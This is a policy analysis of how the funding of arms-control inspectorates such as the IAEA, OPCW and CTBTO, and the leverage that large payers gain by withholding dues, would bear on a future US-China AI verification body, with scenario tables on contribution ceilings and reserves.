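Three existing bodies check weapons treaties in roughly the way an AI verification body would check an AI agreement: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban treaty organisation (CTBTO). All three base their dues on the UN scale, and the United States and China together owe between 42 and 44 percent of each budget. In 2002 the United States forced out the head of the OPCW, partly by threatening to withhold its dues. In 2026 it left most of its OPCW bill unpaid, and the organisation had to plan a pause in operations.

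| Body | US rate, 2026 (%) | Chinese rate, 2026 (%) | Joint share (%) | Limit on the largest payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | 22.000 | 20.004 | 42.0 | 22% |
| IAEA | 25.005 | 19.242 | 44.2 | Base rate set at 25% |
| OPCW | 22.000 | 20.208 | 42.2 | 22% |
| CTBTO (estimates) | 22.6 | 20.5 | 43.1 | None of its own |

### The IAEA and the cost of safeguards

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, work it calls safeguards. It also promotes nuclear safety and helps members use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. Its proposed dues for 2026 total about €439 million, at an exchange rate of one dollar to the euro, and safeguards account for 39 percent of that.

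The formula appears in the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The largest payer has a base rate of 25 percent, and the 21 members at the UN minimum keep their 0.001 percent. The agency multiplies every other member's UN rate by a coefficient that brings the total to 100:

(100 − 25.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22.021) = 0.962

China's UN rate of 20.004 percent therefore becomes 19.243 percent at the IAEA, and Japan's 6.930 becomes 6.666. If the IAEA had copied the UN's 22 percent ceiling, the coefficient would be almost exactly 1. The higher US rate costs the United States about €13 million a year and saves China about €3 million.

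The IAEA lowered the rate of its largest contributor from 27.51 to 25 percent five years after the UN General Assembly had agreed to the same limit. According to IAEA (1977), 2.49 percentage points of the cut were covered by increases that other members were already due to take on because their national incomes had grown, and the other 0.02 points by a new member, so the agency did not have to charge other members extra. The rate has stayed at 25 percent, even though the UN lowered its limit to 22 percent in 2001. One reason may be that the Helms-Biden Act had called for lower limits at the UN's health, food and labour agencies but not at the IAEA.

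The IAEA has separate rules for dividing safeguards costs because poorer members did not want to pay in full for inspections that they saw as mainly serving the security of others. A 1971 resolution gave relief to states whose income per head was less than a third of the average of the ten richest members, and the remaining members made up the difference. The IAEA calls the states that received relief "shielded" and began to phase out the relief in 2006.

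Little of the IAEA's safeguards discount is left. The French edition of the agency's 2026 proposal, *Barème des quotes-parts pour les contributions des États Membres au budget ordinaire* (2025), lists 41 states, most of them among the world's poorest, that still pay only 88 percent of their base rate for safeguards. Their discounts total about €71,000, out of a safeguards bill of €172 million, and almost half of that goes to Vietnam. These discounts are why the final US rate is 25.005 percent instead of 25.

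Until 2024, China was in a group of "shielded" states that paid less than their full base rate for safeguards. It now pays the full rate, about €33 million, compared with €43 million for the United States. China, the second-largest payer, therefore had a discount on inspections for much of the time its economy was catching up.

Both countries have been paying late. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director-general, reported that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon, according to an opinion article in The Korea Times, *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). The two countries' bills for the year total about €194 million. As at the UN, members more than two years in arrears can lose their vote.

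The IAEA has come to rely more on voluntary contributions because some governments insisted on small regular budgets and then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* warns that such contributions can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. The United States has long been a major voluntary donor, and China has become a significant one.

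In August 2026 Grossi told an audience in Washington that he did not find the decision of the United States, the largest payer, to withhold or delay UN dues "illogical", although he added that the dues were an obligation. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* reported that he was seeking the post of UN secretary-general at the time. The United States can veto any candidate for that post, so he had a reason to be tactful that was unrelated to the IAEA's budget.

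### The OPCW and the shortfall of 2026

The OPCW verifies that states have destroyed their chemical weapons and are not making new ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires it to divide its costs by the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership. The UN rates of its 193 members add up to 99.213 percent, mainly because Israel and Egypt have not joined.

OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) shows which members cover the shares of states that don't belong to the organisation. The US rate stays at 22 percent and the smallest contributors stay at 0.001 percent, while all other rates rise by about 1 percent. China's rises to 20.208 percent, which adds about €163,000 to its bill. The increase is small because nearly every state is a member. In an organisation with many absent states, such a ceiling would shift much more of their share onto the second-largest payer.

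Countries with chemical weapons or weapons factories must also reimburse the OPCW for inspecting them. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) puts the US cost at €3.5 million in the 2018 fiscal year and about €350,000 the year after.

Members can pass the OPCW's budget by a two-thirds majority of those voting, so no large payer has a veto. In 2019, Russia and China opposed a budget that funded a new team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and lost the vote 106 to 19, according to Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje*.

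Russia had also tried to put financial pressure on the OPCW. It refused to contribute to a special fund for the team, which was to come from an old budget surplus, and demanded its share of the surplus back. Its ambassador said in an interview, reported in Topky.sk's *Rusko hrozí, že nezaplatí celý príspevok do rozpočtu OPCW na rok 2019*, that Russia would deduct the sum from its 2019 dues if the OPCW refused. Russia owed only about 2 percent of the budget, and the team went ahead.

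US non-payment has been far more damaging. By October 2026 the United States had paid only about 20 percent of its dues for the year, so it still owed some €14 million of the €17.6 million it was assessed under the OPCW's scale. On 23 November the director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The gap was about €20 million, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1 due to lack*. If the United States had paid nothing more since October, its arrears made up about 70 percent of the gap, and China must have paid most of its own €16.2 million.

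The Times of Israel reported in *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve, equal to about a tenth of its budget, or five weeks of spending. Dallafior told staff to pause operational activities in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors and the new government had found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons since the fall of Bashar al-Assad.

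Voluntary contributions covered part of the cost of the Syrian work, but they were not enough to keep it going, because the regular budget pays for some of the staff, travel and security that a donor-funded inspection needs. El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب* reported that Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November. The two gifts equalled about 12 percent of what the United States owed. Both governments reserved the money for particular trust funds, so it could not cover the shortfall in the regular budget.

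Washington has made no specific public demand, so the OPCW can hardly offer a concession, because it does not know which one would bring the money. The State Department told The Washington Post that it supported the OPCW's mission but wanted it to be as efficient and effective as possible within its budget, according to ПРАЙМ's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian summary.

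### The test ban commission

The CTBTO runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions. Its treaty is not in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it, but both have signed it and owe dues. The 1996 resolution that set up the commission divides costs by the UN scale, adjusted for membership, and contains no separate ceiling.

India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia have not signed, and their UN rates add up to 2.4 percent. If the commission raises every other state's rate proportionally to cover that share, the US rate comes to about 22.6 percent and the Chinese rate to about 20.5 percent. The US rate has also been slightly above 22 percent in past years, so the UN ceiling seems to limit the rate the commission starts from but not the final rate.

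The penalty for non-payment is stricter than the UN's. A state that has not paid in full within 365 days of the bill loses its vote until it does. The United States still withheld part of its contribution. In 2001 the Bush administration, which opposed the treaty, announced that it would no longer pay for preparations for on-site inspections. It continued to fund the monitoring stations, which gave it useful data on other countries' tests.

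### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the OPCW in 1997. Members re-elected him in 2000, a year early and without opposition, for a second term due to end in May 2005. In early 2002 the United States began a campaign to remove him. John Bolton, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, led the campaign.

The United States accused Bustani of mismanaging the OPCW's finances, demoralising its staff and pursuing ill-judged initiatives. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the convention, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country while the Bush administration was building a case for war. Bolton denied this and said Bustani was incompetent. Both explanations could be partly true, since officials who disliked Bustani's management would have had more reason to act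 once he got in the way of their Iraq policy.

The United States first asked Brazil to withdraw Bustani, without success. In March it asked the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of elected members, to pass a motion of no confidence in him, but fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. It then called a special session of all the members. On 22 April 2002 they dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Russia, China and Brazil voted against.

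The OPCW was already so short of cash that it had cut back its inspections, partly because countries with chemical weapons, including the United States, were slow to reimburse it for inspecting their sites. American officials then suggested the United States would withhold its dues, 22 percent of the budget, if Bustani stayed. Many delegates feared the organisation would collapse.

The abstentions are the best evidence of how the threat worked. The 48 governments that voted for dismissal were only about a third of the membership. Under the two-thirds rule, 25 votes against would have defeated the motion, so Bustani would have stayed in office if 18 of the 43 abstainers had opposed it. Most of them apparently did not want to endorse the American case but were also unwilling to risk the organisation to keep its director.

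Diplomatic pressure also mattered, and its effect cannot be fully separated from that of financial pressure. The United States had two sources of influence that did not depend on its share of the budget. It was an ally or important partner of many of the states that voted. It also held the world's second-largest declared stock of chemical weapons, after Russia's, so the convention would have lost much of its value if the United States had stopped cooperating.

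A smaller US share would probably not have kept Bustani in office. With a 10 percent share, the threatened loss would have been less than half as large, and a few of the abstainers might have voted against dismissal. But the organisation was already cutting inspections, so losing even 10 percent of its income would have stopped more of them. The demand was also easy for the other members to meet, because they had to give up only one official and most of them had no strong interest in keeping him. A cash reserve large enough to cover a year of US dues would have protected him better, because delegates could then have voted to keep him without fearing that the organisation would collapse.

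Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not review a decision by its highest political body. In July 2003, the tribunal disagreed and set the dismissal aside (Judgment No. 2232). It found the stated reasons too vague and the procedure unfair. It also held that letting members dismiss the head of an organisation at will would expose the officials who run such bodies to political pressure.

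The tribunal awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in moral damages. He had not asked to get his job back, and by then Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had held it for a year. The OPCW paid the compensation, so all its members shared the cost of a dismissal the United States had demanded. The judgment gives future directors-general a legal argument against arbitrary removal, but a ruling 15 months after the dismissal doesn't help an inspectorate keep its director during a dispute.

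### UNESCO after 2011

UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, lost the funding of a large payer, the United States, after its members refused a US demand and admitted Palestine as a member state in October 2011. The vote was 107 to 14, with 52 abstentions. Two US laws from the 1990s prohibit funding for UN bodies that grant full membership to groups without the internationally recognised attributes of statehood. The Obama administration did not want to stop paying, but the laws did not allow it to waive the ban.

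The United States immediately cancelled a $60 million payment due that November. UNESCO had approved a budget of $653 million for 2012–2013 but planned to spend only $465 million, a cut of 29 percent. The cut was larger than the 22 percent US share because UNESCO also had to absorb the missing money from 2011. It froze recruitment, left posts empty and reduced its programmes.

Other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Indonesia and Turkey, gave roughly $75 million to a one-time UNESCO emergency fund, about half of what the United States owed for 2012–2013. After the United States formally left at the end of 2018, UNESCO stopped charging it dues and raised the other members' percentages so that they totaled 100. China's rate rose from about 12 percent to about 15, making it the largest payer.

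UNESCO did not reverse its decision on Palestine. The United States lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference in 2013 and had withheld more than $600 million by the time it withdrew, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress eventually allowed a waiver if paying would help "counter Chinese influence" or serve other national interests. The United States rejoined in July 2023, with Palestine still a member. The Biden administration then requested $25 million in one year's budget for the arrears, which would have taken 24 years to clear at that rate. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave again at the end of 2026.

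The laws did not stop UNESCO from admitting Palestine, but they may have discouraged other agencies from doing so. The next UN specialised agency to admit Palestine as a full member, in 2018, was the industrial development agency UNIDO, which the United States had left in the 1990s. By then, the Palestinian leadership and the agencies that still depended on US dues had seen UNESCO lose its US funding.

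The UNESCO case also shows that an organisation can survive for years without a member that paid 22 percent of its budget, if the remaining members value their decision more than the money and accept a smaller programme. Congress had fixed the penalty in law, so UNESCO had nothing to negotiate with the administration after the vote. In the Bustani case, members could avoid the loss by voting as the United States wanted.

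### Does a security interest protect an inspectorate?

A state that withholds money from an inspectorate also loses some of the information its inspectors collect. This ought to make large payers more careful with the IAEA or the OPCW than with UNESCO, and to some extent it has. The second Trump administration has withdrawn the United States from 66 international organisations, by the Congressional Research Service's count, but has kept it in both inspectorates. The United States also kept paying the OPCW after Palestine joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2018. US law may not have required it to stop, because a state joins the OPCW by joining the convention, without a vote by existing members.

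This interest has not been enough to make the United States pay on time. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, points out that two leading nonproliferation agencies faced limits on their funding even though the State Department had identified them as directly advancing US national security.

One reason is that a large payer can pay separately for the inspections it wants. In the 2019 fiscal year the United States gave the OPCW $10.3 million in voluntary contributions, mostly for work on Syria, on top of an assessed bill of about $17 million. In 2001 it similarly paid for the CTBTO's monitoring stations but not for its inspections. The payer's security interest protects funding for the work it values, while the rest depends on the regular budget.

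Members of an inspectorate also disagree about whether they want it to succeed. Any UNESCO member can ignore a programme it dislikes with little harm to itself, but an inspection can expose a state or its ally. Russia objected to the OPCW team that investigated attacks in Syria because Syria's government was its ally. If Bustani was right, the United States objected to inspections in Iraq because they might have weakened its case for war. A payer in that position saves money and avoids an unwelcome finding by withholding its dues.

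Delay also harms inspections more than it harms UNESCO's programmes. UNESCO could postpone a literacy programme for two years and then resume it. If inspectors stop visiting a site, a state can move material, and later visits may not reveal what happened. Syria's chemical weapons remain dangerous, and could be stolen, until someone destroys them. Losing a smaller share of its income than UNESCO did could therefore force an inspectorate to stop essential work.

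## What changes when two rival states pay over forty percent of an AI verification body?

The body can lose about twice as much money at once, and how likely that is depends on how each rival reacts when the other stops paying. On the UN scale, the body would lose 80 days of spending a year if the United States paid nothing, and 153 if China also paid nothing. A 22 percent ceiling on each state barely changes the second figure. The two rivals might restrain each other, but either could obstruct inspections while still paying in full.

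### Who would pay under existing proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a funding clause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, published it in November 2025. The treaty would ban the largest AI training runs and put many smaller ones under supervision. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate verification under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

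Article III deals with income in one sentence. The regular budget comes from "assessed contributions of members of the Executive Council", and the Council sets each member's share. Other parties to the treaty would owe nothing. The two largest payers would therefore start with a joint share of 100 percent, compared with 42 percent at the UN. A 22 percent ceiling would be impossible, because two states at that limit would raise only 44 percent of the budget, and raising all of it would take at least five.

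The two states that pay the most would also control the spending. The Council adopts the budget, appoints the Director-General for a four-year term and can recall the Director-General early. It makes these decisions by consensus, so one state could not remove the Director-General by winning over a majority, as the United States did with Bustani at the OPCW. But either state could block a second term, or refuse to approve a budget until its demands were met. Article III sets no penalty for arrears. If the Council cannot agree, "the proposed changes are not adopted". That rule might keep last year's budget in force, but it would not help if the Council failed to agree on the body's first budget.

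In their commentary on the article, Scher and colleagues explain why the two powers should be in charge but not why they should pay for everything. They want "to not take a preemptive stand on which countries would join the Executive Council", and they argue that the structure allows "rapid decision-making". The US-Soviet missile treaties they cite as precedents left verification to each party, so the treaties offer no model for dividing a common budget. Scher and colleagues also compare the Council to the IAEA board that oversees nuclear inspections, but the IAEA bills all its members.

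One advantage of the clause over the UN's arrangement is that it links payment to power. A state that joined the Council would start paying and gain a veto at the same time, so no large payer could complain, as the United States did in the 1980s, that small contributors were spending its money. The drawback is that parties outside the Council would pay nothing and have no vote on the budget.

Other work on AI verification contains little about dues. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance, from security features inside AI chips to interviews with staff. Its table of open problems includes funding, but only for research, from sources such as philanthropists and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its appendix on the wider regime has three sections, on accounting for computing power, verifying narrower rules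 and acting on ambiguous findings.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several proposed institutions, including an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a safety treaty with mutual verification. Ansari summarises what each would do but doesn't say who would pay for it, and criticises policy papers for invoking technical controls without considering whether engineers can build them or what they would cost. Meters built into AI chips, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common, so a verification body might need money for years before its best tools worked. If the proposed agency copied the IAEA's scale of member contributions as well as its structure, the United States would owe about 25 percent and China about 19.

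### Official steps by late 2026

By late November 2026, neither the UN nor the US and Chinese governments had announced an AI inspection body or a plan to pay for one. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders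 Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on minimum safety rules, but this is unconfirmed.

None of these steps requires a joint staff or a scale of assessments, because each government can run its end of a hotline with its own officials. *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) reports that Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". Xi had called during the summer for "technological monitoring" and early warning systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, but a government can monitor its own companies without agreeing to admit foreign inspectors.

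The UN process has gone further on paper. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue to build agreement among states (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). In September 2026 more than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, backed a declaration that urged states to explore whether they need a new AI institution, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. Guterres then asked members on 23 November to agree within a year on a framework for AI risks with "independent, credible oversight", in the words of The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (Head Topics, *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*). The next Global Dialogue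 is due in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

China has founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 signatories, as Mills (2026) reported in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. A state with another forum may have less to lose if a shared one runs out of money.

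A verification body that grew out of the UN process would probably follow the UN scale, with the United States and China together paying 42 percent. One that grew out of the US-Chinese dialogue could look more like the MIRI draft, with two payers and no ceiling.

### Two payers and one reserve

The one-payer model compares the money a state withholds with the organisation's slack. With two payers, their withholding stops essential work if

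*f* × *a* + *g* × *b* > *s*

Here *a* and *b* are the two states' shares of the budget, *f* and *g* are the fractions they withhold, and *s* is the slack. Shares of 22 and 20 percent, close to the UN rates, give these results when a state pays nothing.

| Slack (% of income) | Only the United States refuses | Only China refuses | Both refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Work stops | Work stops | Work stops |
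| 20 to 22 | Work stops | Work continues | Work stops |
| 22 to 42 | Work continues | Work continues | Work stops |
| Above 42 | Work continues | Work continues | Work continues |

A body with 30 percent slack would count as safe under the one-payer model, but it is safe only while at least one of the two states keeps paying.

Two states that each pay part of their dues can do as much harm as one that pays nothing. If each pays half, the body loses 21 percent of its income, almost as much as if the United States paid nothing. If the body can lose 15 percent of its income before essential work stops, the United States alone would have to withhold 68 percent of its dues to stop that work, while the two states together would need to withhold only 36 percent each. Under a rule like Article 19, they could withhold that share for more than five years before losing their votes.

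Reserves also run out sooner if both states refuse to pay. A reserve worth a tenth of the annual budget, like the OPCW's, would cover the missing US dues for five and a half months, but would cover both states' dues for less than three.

### Four cases on a budget of $200 million

Suppose the body spends $200 million a year, a hypothetical figure between the budgets of the OPCW and the IAEA. The United States would owe $44 million, China $40 million and all other members $116 million. Suppose also that the body could lose 30 percent of its budget, or $60 million, and still operate. That is a generous assumption, given how close the UN came to failure in 2025 after losing 17 percent.

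| Case | Missing ($ million) | Days of spending lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States withholds | 44 | 80 | Work continues |
| China withholds in reply | 84 | 153 | Work stops |
| Both withhold for the same demand | 84 | 153 | Work stops |
| The United States withholds, China fills the gap | 0 | 0 | Work continues, and China pays 42% |

If only the United States withholds its contribution, the body loses $44 million and has $16 million of slack left. The other members, including China, could replace the money by raising their contributions by 28 percent. If only China withheld, the loss would be $40 million and the increase 25 percent. With slack of only 15 percent, or $30 million, either refusal would stop essential work.

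If China responds to a US refusal to pay by withholding its own payment, the combined loss is $24 million more than the body can absorb. The body could have survived the US refusal alone. If Washington wants inspectors to stay out of certain data centres, for example, the effect on bargaining depends on the conditions China sets.

| China's response | What the body gains by giving in to the United States |
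|---|---|
| Pays whatever happens | $44 million |
| Withholds until the United States pays | $84 million |
| Withholds to press the opposite demand | $44 million, with China's $40 million still missing |
| Pays, but threatens to withhold if the body gives in | $4 million |

If China withholds its contribution until the United States pays, American leverage nearly doubles, because one concession to Washington would bring back both contributions. If China instead demands the opposite of what Washington wants, the body can't satisfy both. With slack of 30 percent, it would need only one contribution back and could settle with whichever state asked for less. It would need both if its slack were 15 percent, so settling with one state wouldn't be enough.

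Only the last response protects the body. It reduces the gain from giving in to $4 million, which is hardly worth a change in inspections, and China never has to withhold anything if the body refuses. But it works only if the body believes that China would carry out the threat.

**Both withhold to press for the same thing.** The two then bargain as one payer with a 42 percent share, and a single concession brings back $84 million. To refuse it and keep the budget whole, the other members would have to raise their contributions by 72 percent, which would take Japan's bill from about $14 million to $24 million. Governments of that size could easily afford the difference, but few have volunteered it in similar crises. When the United States left dues unpaid at UNESCO and the OPCW, gifts from other governments replaced only part of the money.

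**One withholds and the other offers to fill the gap.** If China covers the $44 million that the United States withholds, no work stops and the American threat loses its force. But China then pays a total of $84 million, or 42 percent of the budget. The body could have survived the American shortfall, but now it depends on China for more money than it could survive losing. The same problem arises if the United States covers a Chinese shortfall.

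A ceiling on assessed contributions would not prevent this, because the extra money would be a gift. If the ceiling covered gifts as well, China could add only $4 million, and $40 million would still be missing. The body might prefer to run a smaller programme for a year if it had enough slack, but with little slack it would have to choose between closing and relying on one power.

The prospect of such an offer might persuade the first state to pay. Concern about Chinese influence helped bring the United States back to UNESCO, but it soon decided to leave again, so fear of a rival does not reliably make a state pay.

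### Why the ceiling barely affects the pair

A ceiling limits each state's share but not the combined share of two states, and it shifts part of the richer rival's bill to the other. The United States pays 22 percent of the UN budget, and China pays 20 percent, which is about a quarter of the rest. If the other members cover a cut in the US rate in proportion to their own rates, China pays about a quarter of each point cut, so the two states' combined share falls by only about three-quarters of a point.

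On the present UN scale, the ceiling lowered the combined US and Chinese share from 44.7 to 42.0 percent, with China taking on less than a quarter of the amount removed from the US share. At the notional body, the ceiling would cut the US bill by $6.6 million and raise China's by $1.3 million. If both states then refused to pay, the body would lose 153 days of spending instead of 163.

If an uncapped United States also paid its part of the relief for poorer states, it would owe about 28.7 percent and China roughly 19, so the body would lose around 174 days of funding a year if both refused to pay. The ceiling would reduce that loss by only three weeks. If the body could absorb a 30 percent shortfall, it would survive a refusal by the United States alone but fail if China refused too, with or without the ceiling.

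### Rivals as a check on each other

Two rivals may still be safer than one dominant payer with the same total share. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, which is built on mutual suspicion, the United States and China each run their own verification effort and receive everything the Technical Body learns. They make this argument about inspections, but it extends to money. A state that relies on the body for assurance that its rival is not secretly training a dangerous system has a reason to keep the body open and to resist a rival that tries to weaken it. Only a second large payer can threaten to withhold its own money if the body gives in to the first, which cuts the value of a concession from $44 million to $4 million.

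A simple calculation supports this view, within limits. Suppose any large payer has a 10 percent chance of refusing to pay in a given year. A body that gets 42 percent of its income from one payer then has a 10 percent chance of losing that 42 percent. If two states split the 42 percent and decide independently, the chance of losing both contributions is 1 percent, and the chance of losing only one is 18 percent. The average loss is 4.2 percent of income either way.

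Balancing payments between two rivals makes the body safer if it has large reserves, but less safe if it doesn't. With slack of 30 percent, the balance makes the body ten times less likely to have to stop essential work. With slack of 15 percent, it raises the share of years in which the body would have to stop from 10 to 19 percent, because either rival could cause the failure alone.

The two measures of contributor concentration lead to different conclusions. If two states pay 22 and 20 percent instead of one state paying 42 percent, the joint share is unchanged, but its contribution to the Herfindahl index falls by about half, from 1,764 to 884. The index is the better guide if the two states decide separately whether to pay, and the joint share is better if they tend to stop paying at the same time.

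### A shared interest in weak inspection

The United States and China have the most reason to want strict inspections of each other, but they also have the most to hide. Scher and colleagues say most frontier AI development is centred in these two countries, so most of the inspectors' work would take place there. They accept that verification could leak sensitive information and would impose costs on industry, and Baker and colleagues warn of similar harms. Both governments could therefore gain from inspectors who were strict in other countries and lenient in theirs, though neither paper predicts that the two would conspire to weaken the body.

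The two states could weaken the body without withholding money. Under the MIRI draft, they could approve a budget too small for the job, and no other party would have a vote. In a larger organisation, they could press for low spending every year, as some governments did at the IAEA, and pay separately for the checks they wanted. Each would still have its own intelligence services to watch the other. Smaller countries without such services would depend on the body for most of what they knew, so underfunding would hurt them most.

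The United States and China could both stop paying without agreeing to do so, even if fear of each other's secret projects would keep them from making a deal to defund the inspectors. Together they almost certainly owe most of the UN's unpaid peacekeeping dues, and there is no public evidence that they planned it. Each may have had its own reasons to delay. If China stopped paying every time the United States did, the chance of losing both contributions would rise from 1 percent to 10 percent, and having two payers would no longer be an advantage.

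### Access may matter more than money

The MIRI draft gives both states easier ways to apply pressure than the budget, contrary to what both of these arguments assume. A challenge inspection, which examines a site that another party suspects, needs the consensus of the Executive Council. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of a data centre in their own country without withholding any money. Even after the Council approves an inspection, the inspected state has to accept the members of the team.

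Either power could also hold up some training runs in any member country, because runs above a lower threshold need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A state that wanted more freedom could leave the organisation, as the United States has repeatedly left UNESCO, and end both its payments and its cooperation. On this view, a ceiling on dues protects the body from one of the weaker threats it faces.

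Money still matters even if a state can refuse inspectors access, because withholding dues carries different risks. Baker and colleagues point out that other states could presume a violation when a government refuses to cooperate with verification, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Unpaid dues are harder to interpret, because a government can blame its legislature or a budget dispute, and its rivals can't easily prove that it wanted to weaken the inspections. A cash shortage can also stop inspections everywhere, while refusing access usually protects one site. A state that wanted to escape scrutiny without looking guilty might therefore choose to withhold money.

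### What evidence would settle the disagreement

Each power's reason to keep paying depends largely on how well it could verify the other's conduct without the body. Baker and colleagues say that national intelligence may work without the other side's cooperation, but that its effectiveness is unclear. They also expect that states could evade most chip-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors will at first need continuous physical access to the chips. If they are right, neither government could replace the inspectors with satellites and spies, and both would have a strong reason to keep paying. Field trials of these methods could test whether inspectors need that access before anyone writes a budget.

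China voted against funding the OPCW team that investigated chemical attacks in Syria, while the United States gave extra money for the organisation's work there. This suggests that the two states disagree about what inspectors should do and might make conflicting demands of an AI verification body, which favours the view that rivals would check each other. But both have paid the IAEA late, so their opposing aims have not kept its income steady.

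Payment records could show whether one state's refusal to pay makes the other's more likely. Those for the UN's regular budget show no sign of this so far. China still paid in full in 2025, when the United States paid nothing, and it finished paying almost two months earlier in 2026. The peacekeeping debts are less reassuring. A few years of data cannot establish a pattern, but if a body planned for the two states to refuse separately and they refused together, it would have to cover more than 42 percent of its budget instead of 22.

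The founding treaty would determine how much funding matters compared with access to sites. If each large payer can veto inspections of its own sites, as in the MIRI draft, that veto weakens the body more than any plausible scale of assessments would. If a majority can order an inspection and members treat a refusal as a violation, a state has more to lose by obstructing inspectors and more reason to withhold its dues instead. Stronger inspection rules would therefore increase the body's need for secure funding.

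## How low would a ceiling have to be, and who would pay the difference?

If an AI verification body could keep working after losing 30 percent of its income, a 15 percent ceiling on each state's share would let it survive a refusal to pay by both the United States and China. If it could withstand only a smaller loss, the ceiling would have to be lower, at no more than half that loss. On the UN scale, a 15 percent ceiling would raise other members' dues by about a fifth. In a body with few members, their dues would rise much more.

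### Lower ceilings on the UN scale

The table uses the 2025–2027 rates in the UN General Assembly resolution, with the US and Chinese rates cut to the ceiling and every other state's rate raised by the same proportion. The UN's method would not raise rates for states at the floor or for least developed countries at their limit, but those states pay so little that exempting them would barely change the results.

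| | Present scale | 15% ceiling | 10% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (%) | 22.00 | 15.00 | 10.00 |
| China (%) | 20.00 | 15.00 | 10.00 |
| Japan (%) | 6.93 | 8.36 | 9.56 |
| Germany (%) | 5.69 | 6.87 | 7.85 |
| United Kingdom (%) | 3.99 | 4.82 | 5.51 |
| India (%) | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.53 |
| Joint share of the United States and China (%) | 42.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Days of spending lost if both refuse | 153 | 110 | 73 |
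| Herfindahl index | 1,043 | 682 | 503 |

Other members' rates would rise by 21 percent under a 15 percent ceiling and by 38 percent under a 10 percent ceiling. A ceiling of 20 percent, which Congress set as its next target in 1999, would do very little. The joint share of the United States and China would fall to 40 percent, and if both refused to pay, the body would still lose enough money to cover 146 days of spending.

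Dividing 10,000 by the Herfindahl index gives the number of equal payers that would produce the same concentration. For the present UN scale that number is about 10, although 193 states contribute. A 15 percent ceiling raises it to about 15, and a 10 percent ceiling to about 20. The United States and China account for 884 points of the index now but only 200 under a 10 percent ceiling. The other members' part rises from 159 to 303 because the largest of them pay much more.

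With slack of only 15 percent, the ceiling would have to be 7.5 percent. Japan and Germany would then reach it too, because they would take on part of what the United States and China no longer paid. The four states would pay 30 percent between them, and every other member would pay 54 percent more than it does today. Judging by the UN's cash crisis in 2025, a new body's slack may be nearer to 15 percent than to 30.

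### The case against low ceilings

For the hypothetical body with a budget of $200 million, a 15 percent ceiling would add $24 million to the bills of the other members, including $2.9 million for Japan. A 10 percent ceiling would add $44 million, including $5.3 million for Japan. Rich countries could easily afford these increases. It would be harder to win support for a 10 percent ceiling at the UN, where it would cost Japan an extra $91 million a year on the 2026 budget.

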